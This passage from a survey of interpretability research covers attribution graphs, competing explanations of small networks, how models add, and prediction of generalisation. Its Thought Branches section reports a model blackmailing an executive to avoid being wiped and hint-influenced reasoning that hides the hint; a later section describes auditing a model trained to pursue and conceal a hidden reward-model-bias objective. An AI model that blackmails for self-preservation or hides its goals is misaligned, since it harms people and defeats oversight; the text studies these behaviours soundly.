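To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and the measured influence may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also breaks down each attention score separately, although softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of the others. A researcher therefore still has to check by hand why a head did not attend to other positions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for the directions in which queries and keys match, without relying on a dictionary of features. *HeadVis*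 (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic has since introduced for examining attention heads.

### Graphs of neurons and automatic descriptions

Attribution graphs can be built without a transcoder. In their first comparisons, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons. But *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Their method leaves the original model's calculation unchanged and simplifies only the backward pass that computes influence. No transcoder has to be trained, and there are no reconstruction errors to account for. However, a neuron may still respond to unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to label.

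ADAG automates the labelling and grouping. It describes each neuron by how much of its activation comes from each word in the prompt and how much it contributes to each likely output token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low when either one is low. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but promote different answers therefore tend to end up in different groups. Because ADAG compares neurons over a set of prompts, researchers can follow a group from one prompt to another.

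A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. Another model, or another call to the same one, tries to predict the group's scores from each description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. For eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas prompt, predictions from the automatic descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true scores, compared with 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For outputs, the correlations were 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The same model both wrote and tested the output descriptions, which may have given the automatic ones an advantage.

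Arora and colleagues ran the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% after the Dallas prompt. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered that probability to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma", the first word of another state capital, to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first tokens of capital cities made "Texas" the most probable answer, at 93.4%. These results agree with the two steps found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The process needed no human labels, although the researchers still had to choose the number of groups.

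They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. With no intervention, 28% of replies gave harmful advice. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as one would expect from the label. One would also expect an increase from switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", but none of the 50 replies then gave harmful advice.

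## What an explanation of one prediction establishes

In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt does not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but in the attribution graph, features for her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which then promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder disorder.

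This result shows only that strongly suppressing these features changes this model's answer to this prompt from visual disturbances to decreased appetite. Each further claim needs its own evidence.

To claim that the features are *necessary*, a researcher should replace their activations with realistic values, such as those from a similar patient without preeclampsia. Lindsey and colleagues instead set the features to negative multiples of their original activations. Changing an activation from 2 to −2 alters its contribution twice as much as changing it to 0, so this method can do more than remove the feature. Even a test with realistic values would establish that the features are necessary only on this prompt, since the model might ask a migraine patient about her vision for a different reason.

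To test whether they are *sufficient*, a researcher could activate them in a prompt about a patient without these symptoms and check whether the model still produces a question about vision. A positive result would also depend on the rest of the prompt, which has to include a request for a symptom.

Besides the preeclampsia features, the *whole cause* includes the pregnancy features, which were by far their strongest input, as well as the attention patterns and everything in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues also describe "boring" features, such as those that represent only that an addition prompt is about numbers. The answer depends on these too, but simplified diagrams usually leave them out.

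A researcher has to repeat the intervention on a sample of other prompts before claiming that the model uses the same mechanism on them. If the intervention works on all 20 prompts drawn at random from a stated population, the failure rate in that population is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and say they suspect but can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

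### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation can pass every standard test and still have rivals that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including

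$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". A mechanistic explanation should identify which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested each possible circuit in it by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

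The same neuron can get different labels depending on the cut-off above which its activation counts as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.6 when one of them is, and 1.3 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the cut-off is 0.3 and "and" if it is 1.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test each match, they swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

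Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

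These counts are partly inflated. The search kept every circuit that passed, so the same circuit with an idle connection added could count as a new one. The test was also lenient, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a circuit passed if its answers were right, however confident they were. A task with more varied inputs should rule out more candidates, which fits the lower counts in networks that learned several gates. But the search also ignored gates spread over several neurons, which lowers the counts. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away in them. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

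One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention that Makelov and others objected to explanations that rely on normally dormant pathways, and that Wu and others answered that such explanations still help people predict and control the model. This is a good answer for someone who wants to make the model write "is" instead of "are", but such an explanation doesn't show why the model wrote "are", because a dormant pathway had no part in that.

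*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. A firing biological neuron, for example, can be one component of a mechanism and also have a mechanism of its own, made of ion channels. Neither description is more real, and the choice between them depends on the researcher's goal.

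This removes the conflict between explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Some of those explanations may still conflict less than they appear to. The neuron with activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.3 tracks how many inputs are 1, and the labels "or" and "and" each discard part of that information. A richer vocabulary than logic gates would replace the two labels with one description. But it would not help a researcher choose between two separate sets of neurons that can each compute XOR alone. Running each set alone tests whether it is sufficient, so the researcher would also have to find out what each contributes when the whole network runs.

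### Three accounts of how models add

Researchers have given at least three accounts of how language models add two numbers. Take 36 + 59.

On the first account, the model does arithmetic with a collection of *heuristics*. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues attribute arithmetic in several open models to many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logits of all answers from 90 to 99, another adds 2 to all answers ending in 5, and a third adds 1 to all odd answers. Together they add 5 to the logit of 95, but only 3 to the logits of 85 and 93.

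Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue instead for *rotation*. In their account, models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of different periods with a straight line, and add them by combining angles, as in the Clock algorithm. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95. An error of 10° would shift the answer by about three on the circle of 100, but only by about 0.3 on the circle of 10, too little to change the last digit.

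Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and then for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and then features for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

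All three descriptions could be true of the same model, since one describes single neurons, another the geometry of the number vectors, and the third groups of features. The circle of 100 could supply the estimate and the circle of 10 the last digit, so each path might get its result by rotation. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 and promotes answers ending in 5 would also count as a heuristic.

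The two accounts differ on how the model gets from 6 and 9 to 5. Lindsey and colleagues describe this step as a lookup table, which stores the result for each pair of digits separately, whereas rotation uses the same operation for every pair. Removing the entry for 6 and 9 should therefore damage 36 + 59 and spare 32 + 54, but damaging the circle of 10 should affect both. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features in a related task, the last digit changed from 5 to 8, as expected if the model uses a lookup table. But these were transcoder features, and training a transcoder penalises having many features active at once, so the transcoder might split one smooth rotation into separate features for separate pairs of digits. The accounts also come from different models, which may not all add in the same way.

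The explanation of 36 + 59 already relied on many other prompts. To label the features, the researchers measured each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Without those measurements, they could not have known that a feature responded to any numbers ending in 6 and 9 rather than to 36 and 59 in particular.

The feature was also active in texts that contain no sum. For example, the model correctly predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. This was the task in which swapping the features changed the prediction to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model predicted that an observation that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. These examples show that the feature has a role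 beyond written arithmetic, but they don't show what share of additions depend on it, because the researchers found them among texts on which it was active.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation had the same features as the graph for the bare sum. The reply was partly right, since the model combines 6 and 9 to find the last digit. But it left out the estimate near 92 and described a carrying step that the researchers did not find. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. This was a single exchange. Because a pruned graph can omit a step, the estimate missing from the reply is better evidence of a mismatch than the carrying step missing from the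 graph.

### One chain of reasoning is one draw

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers differs from an explanation it gives afterwards, because the written steps become part of the input for the answer. But the steps vary from run to run. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a single chain of reasoning is therefore not enough to find out what caused a decision.

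In the main test, a model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. Alex learns from emails that Kyle, an executive, is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmails him. If its reasoning includes "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", a reader would naturally take this as the motive.

For each of four open reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They did this for every sentence. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

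$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of final actions with the sentence in place, $A'$ is the action after resampling, and $T_i$ is the new sentence. If there were only two possible actions, and replacing a sentence lowered the probability of blackmail from 60% to 40%, its importance would be about 0.08 nats. A drop to 57% would give only 0.002.

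After an idea is removed, a model often generates it again, which can hide its effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and called the number of attempts the idea's *resilience*. They recalculated its importance using only continuations in which it never reappeared.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, so removing them made almost no difference. Statements that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had a larger effect.

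The result for plans follows partly from how the revised measure works. A chain that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, so selecting such chains also selects against blackmail. The result for self-preservation is harder to explain this way, because such selection would tend to exaggerate a sentence's importance. But that result covers only sentences, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal state could differ from what it writes, so a motive might influence the decision without appearing in the text.

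They also compared two ways of changing a chain. Inserting sentences from other chains, or handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point had much larger effects, and some of these interventions eliminated blackmail completely. So when a handwritten edit has no effect, the reason may be that the sentence didn't fit the chain.

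The researchers also studied influences that the reasoning never mentions. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence, the first two, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. This is like activation patching, but with sentences instead of activations.

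The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues copied more of the chain. Some rise was inevitable, because every chain ended in the hinted answer, but a gradual rise suggests that no single sentence was responsible. When the model had seen a hint, it also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, and that word often comes before it reconsiders. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, so someone looking for one false step in the reasoning may not find one.

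In another experiment, on screening job applicants, 99% of the reasoning chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified had a strong effect.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations. The experiments also used a narrow range of prompts, so the finding on self-preservation may not apply outside the blackmail scenario.

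### Starting from behaviour or from the internals

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that explanations need evidence from a much wider range of situations. They criticize attempts to decide whether to trust a model, or how to steer it, by finding internal states that function as beliefs, desires or intentions. They argue that current internal tests cannot distinguish between states that matter in different ways.

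A person can *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. Beliefs and acceptances both guide action and have to be fairly consistent, so an internal state could pass the usual tests for either. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

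Friedman and Duede make a similar point in reply to Iwan Williams, who questioned whether the features for planned rhymes amount to intentions, partly because a rhyme that the model doesn't choose can still influence the line. They argue that people also keep a plan B in mind while carrying out plan A, so the same trace is consistent with both interpretations.

Their model for a better method comes from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and change their signals when another fish interferes. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

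Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training, instructions, prompts, available tools, and the conversation so far. They cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. An explanation of the first answer alone would not have revealed these shifts.

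Friedman and Duede don't reject mechanistic research, but they don't think it will provide the largest part of the explanation. They also admit that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. Their argument is most convincing for beliefs and intentions, which people define partly by how they operate across situations. It is less convincing for a question such as whether the model identified Texas before answering "Austin", because an intervention on one prompt can address that directly.

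Behaviour can also provide evidence about such steps, as the timing of Cummins's multiplying machines did. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for error patterns typical of a particular algorithm. If a model adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, a bad estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, an answer of 105 would fit this account. An answer of 85 would be ambiguous, because the school method also gives 85 if the 1 isn't carried.

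Lindsey and colleagues argue for starting inside the model because researchers still have to think of a hypothesis before they can test it. They expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more complex. Guessing takes longer when each test is slow. If the twentieth guess is right and each guess takes two days to test, the search takes 40 days. They report that with an attribution graph, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer.

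Several results surprised the researchers, including the finding that a model chose rhymes in advance. They also studied a model with a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They expected features for these biases to be active only when the subject was relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

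This is reasonable evidence that looking inside the model can suggest new hypotheses. It is weaker evidence that nobody would have thought of them otherwise, since the researchers did not record their guesses beforehand and call their own verdict subjective. The times they report also apply only when the method works, which it did on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also started with some knowledge of the model's behaviour, since they chose to study rhyme and addition because they already knew it could do both. To measure how much the graphs add, researchers could write down the mechanisms they expect before opening each graph, then count how often the graph leads to a confirmed mechanism that was not on the list.

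## Testing behavioural and mechanistic evidence against each other

An explanation of one prediction usually implies something about other inputs, and a researcher can test that by running the model on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a requirement for acting on an interpretation, which must also be falsifiable and reproducible. In one of its examples, on gender in machine translation, the evidence fits both a reading in which the model uses professions as a proxy for gender and one in which it uses gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, but they make different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and only testing those predictions can show which reading justifies an intervention.

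For subject–verb agreement, a study that combines both kinds of evidence could go as follows:

1. Establish the behaviour on a stated population of sentences, with a separate score for each sentence structure. Suppose the model gets 95% right.
2. Choose the cases to explain by a rule fixed in advance, such as ten sentences at random plus the five errors with the largest logit differences.
3. Explain those cases with activation patching or attribution graphs, and check the explanations by intervening.
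4. Write down what the explanations predict for new sentences, especially sentences on which rival explanations disagree.
5. Run the model on the new sentences and compare the predictions with those of a simple rule that ignores the internals.

Patching might show, for example, that the model takes the number of the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" from "keys". It could be using "keys" because it is the subject or because it is the first noun. After "Near the cabinet the keys", a model that uses the subject should favour "are", and one that uses the first noun should favour "is".

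The comparison in the last step matters because this model is right 95% of the time, so predicting that it will always be right succeeds just as often. An explanation that also predicts 95% of the outputs may add nothing. One solution is to score the predictions on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that always predicting a correct output succeeds only half the time.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

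Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a similar ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$, a string of length $n$ satisfies the counting rule when

$$o(n) = c(n),$$

and the nesting rule when, in addition, $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The networks all learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy, so their answers could not reveal which rule they had learned.

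The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "())(()". The counting rule accepts these strings and the nesting rule rejects them. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string, three rejected every one, and many fell in between. Another 18 accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because the rule misclassifies many of those strings.

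Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from attention patterns on ordinary strings. In some networks, an attention head separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. The absence of such a head was a less reliable predictor, since 32% of the networks that rejected most test strings did not have one.

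They then compared predictors on networks left out of the fitting. The scores below are AUCs for telling networks that follow the nesting rule from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Random networks left out | A whole training setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

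The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The settings were more useful than looking inside the network when the predictor had seen other networks with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but attention still helped. The general statistics predicted slightly better than the head, even though none was designed to detect nesting, so the prediction did not need the readable explanation.

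The second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that had learned the grammatical rule would begin the question with "Does", and one that moved the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". The presence of an attention head that picked out the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted use of the grammatical rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 models had the head, these figures imply that about 76% of models with it followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 40% of those without it. The difference is useful but would not justify much confidence about any single model.

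Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. In the bracket networks, they replaced all attention patterns with uniform attention. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Networks with another type followed it more, so those heads had been reducing adherence to the rule even though their presence predicted it. In the question-forming models, disabling the heads made almost no difference.

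A correct forecast therefore doesn't confirm the mechanism it was based on. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself. But their approach requires many similar models, because it finds the correlation between a head and a rule by comparing models. A researcher with only one commercial model needs some other reason to think that an internal pattern will predict its behaviour.

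The intervention results also depended on the inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. A researcher who disabled a head and tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the head did nothing.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer to each of many inputs was correct. Researchers understand the model's mechanisms well for some of the tasks, such as naming an indirect object or checking whether a price falls within a range, but only partly for others, such as multiple-choice exam questions.

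Huang and colleagues did not know exactly what text the model had trained on, so they defined "out of distribution" inputs relative to the task. They changed details that should not affect how the task is solved, such as the currency of the prices or the language of the names, and kept the changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Rephrasing the indirect-object task, for instance, lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%.

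Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed an intermediate result that it normally uses when it answers correctly. In the indirect-object task, that result is whether the answer is the first or the second name:

1. On familiar sentences that the model gets right, use distributed alignment search to find the activations that carry this result.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and save those activations.
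3. Insert them into runs on several familiar sentences with different names.
4. Count how often the output changes to the name in the expected position.

The score for the new sentence is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $k$ is the number of familiar sentences, $y_i$ is the answer that the proposed mechanism predicts for run $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer that the patched model gives. Suppose the answer to the new sentence is its first name. If inserting its activations makes the model choose the first name in eight of ten familiar sentences, the score is 0.8. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position properly, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

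Huang and colleagues compared this with confidence scores, which average the log-probabilities of tokens in the answer, and with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict correctness from activations. These AUCs are for five of the ten changes they tested:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
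| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam question, distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The gains were largest where researchers knew the algorithm for the task. On the rephrased Harry Potter prompt, its lead over confidence was smaller than the variation between repeated measurements.

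There was much less reason to prefer counterfactual simulation on familiar inputs. A probe predicted correctness on the price task with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.91 for simulation, and confidence did slightly better than simulation on exam questions (0.81 against 0.79). The probe's AUC fell to 0.63 when the currency changed, apparently because it had learned a sign of correctness that held only for the original prompts.

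These results are good evidence that a model's internals can add information to its output probabilities. However, counterfactual simulation needs $k$ extra runs for every prediction, and the baselines did not include an obvious behavioural test that uses the same number of runs: rewording the new prompt $k$ times and checking whether the answers agree. Counterfactual simulation also needs a proposed algorithm and a set of verified correct answers, which are unlikely to exist for an open-ended request.

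Huang and colleagues found that locations that were better at changing the output in the expected way were generally better at predicting correctness too. Some activations in early layers, however, had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed those intermediate results easily whether or not it went on to make a mistake. Conversely, Li and colleagues found heads that predicted a rule without supporting it. Causal importance is therefore a sensible guide to where to look for a predictor, but neither property guarantees the other.

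### Circuit stability

If a model applies one method throughout a task, its important connections should be similar for different parts of that task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measurement. For a set of inputs $s$, every connection $e$ gets an importance score

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\big],$$

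where $L$ measures performance, $M$ is the model and $M_{\setminus e}$ is the model without that connection. Sun ranks the connections for each set and compares the rankings with Spearman correlation. A task's stability is the average correlation between its subsets.

The main test was addition in Gemma-2-2b. Sun split the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and measured how important each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections was in each group. The importance rankings tended to be similar among groups with a longer first number, and also among groups with a longer second number, but they differed between these two sets. Since $a+b=b+a$, a model with a general method for addition should have treated both sets alike.

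Its accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers. It added a six-digit and a two-digit number correctly 70% of the time when the longer number came first, but only 47% when it came second. Accuracy also fell sharply between neighbouring families, from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% for a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

The circuits correspond to performance on the *same* groups of problems, which is a weaker result than predicting performance on unseen inputs. Sun had to run the model on all 64 groups to measure the circuits, and an ordinary accuracy test on those groups would have revealed the same gaps. The measurement could be more useful if circuits from short problems predicted accuracy on longer ones. The direction of cause is also unclear, since poor performance might itself make the importance scores noisy and lower the correlation.

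High stability isn't always desirable. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but it changed which of the model's connections were important, and performance fell by 40%. When an expression contains "and", brackets can change the order of evaluation, so the model should process the versions with and without brackets differently. The model did so, and its performance was steadier. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher already knows which inputs the model should process in the same way.

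In a third experiment, asking two larger models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on sports questions and the stability of their circuits. Sun split these questions at random rather than by type, so, as Sun acknowledges, stability here measures how much the importance scores vary between samples, not whether the model uses one method for different kinds of question.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that tests forecasts about harder problems. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve variants of it, such as the same geometry problem with new side lengths. If the model fails most of the variants, the organisers count its success on the original as fragile. They plan to use 30 unpublished test problems and at least eight models, or about 240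 cases.

The organisers plan to publish the leaderboard on 1 December 2026, so final results are not yet available. In their trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the internal representations was right 58.4% of the time (± 7.5), and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the written reasoning was right 69.2% (± 10.1). Guessing would score 50%. The ranges overlap, so this is only a hint that uncertainty is the better signal.

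The winning score may not show whether activations help, because the rules let entrants combine them with token probabilities and other black-box statistics. The organisers would need to compare entries with and without activations. That comparison would also have to account for the 240 cases sharing only 30 problems, since cases from the same problem are not independent, like sentences from one template.

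### Sampling against internal estimates for rare outputs

Internal evidence could help most with rare outputs, because random samples usually contain none of them. If a model produces some token on one in ten million inputs, a test of 65,536 random inputs would almost always give an estimated probability of zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of doing better on Transformers with one, two or four layers. They specified a distribution of inputs and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the token more common, then corrects for the change:

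$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $D$ is the original distribution and $t$ is the rare token. If each input that triggers $t$ were 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $D$, about 66 of 65,536 runs would produce $t$. Weighting each of those runs by 1/10,000 would then give the correct probability, about one in ten million.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would choose the token. It doesn't require an example of the model choosing it. Suppose the token's logit minus the highest competing logit is normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2. The model would choose the token only when this difference is at least five standard deviations above the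 mean, which has a probability of about $3\times10^{-7}$. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit. With a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 2, it would be about 20 times smaller.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. This result only partly supports behavioural evidence, because Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find promising inputs. Access to the internals helped mainly by improving the search for examples, and less by removing the need for them.

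Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has since made it a general goal to compete with sampling using *mechanistic estimates*, which derive a property of a network's outputs from its weights and structure instead of averaging over sampled runs. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, such an estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Researchers can use this standard to score an explanation without judging whether it sounds convincing.

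The mean squared error of sampling is the square of its standard error, or $p(1-p)/n$ for an output with probability $p$ and $n$ runs. This standard is hard to match for common outputs, since with $p=0.5$ and a million runs the typical error is only 0.0005. It can be too easy for rare outputs. If $p$ is $10^{-7}$ and there are 100,000 runs, the typical error is $10^{-6}$, ten times the probability itself. A method that always estimated zero would have a smaller squared error, even though its estimates would be uninformative. Estimates of rare outputs therefore also need a test of *relative* error, such as whether they come within a factor of ten of the true probability.

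The networks in this work are still much simpler than commercial language models. ARC made its early progress on wide networks with random weights, and the trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a challenge it released in 2026, have fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For a large language model, the practical choices are still to sample, search for triggering inputs, or extrapolate from the probabilities of many queries, as Jones and colleagues did.

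### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In most audits nobody knows whether there is anything to find, so it is hard to tell whether a method works well or its result was luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking other people to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to satisfy the biases of reward models. Lindsey and colleagues also studied this hidden goal, using attribution graphs. The model also exploited biases that its training had described but never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find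 it.

This difference cannot be credited to interpretability alone. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried behavioural attacks and searched the training data, which included documents about the reward models' biases. A search could therefore lead almost directly to the answer. Four teams are also too few to measure the effect of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

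In a follow-up in the same paper, researchers who knew the model's concealed objective tested techniques separately. One of the techniques that revealed the objective was purely behavioural. It had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective was less effective. This still required control over the chat format, which many commercial services don't give to outsiders.

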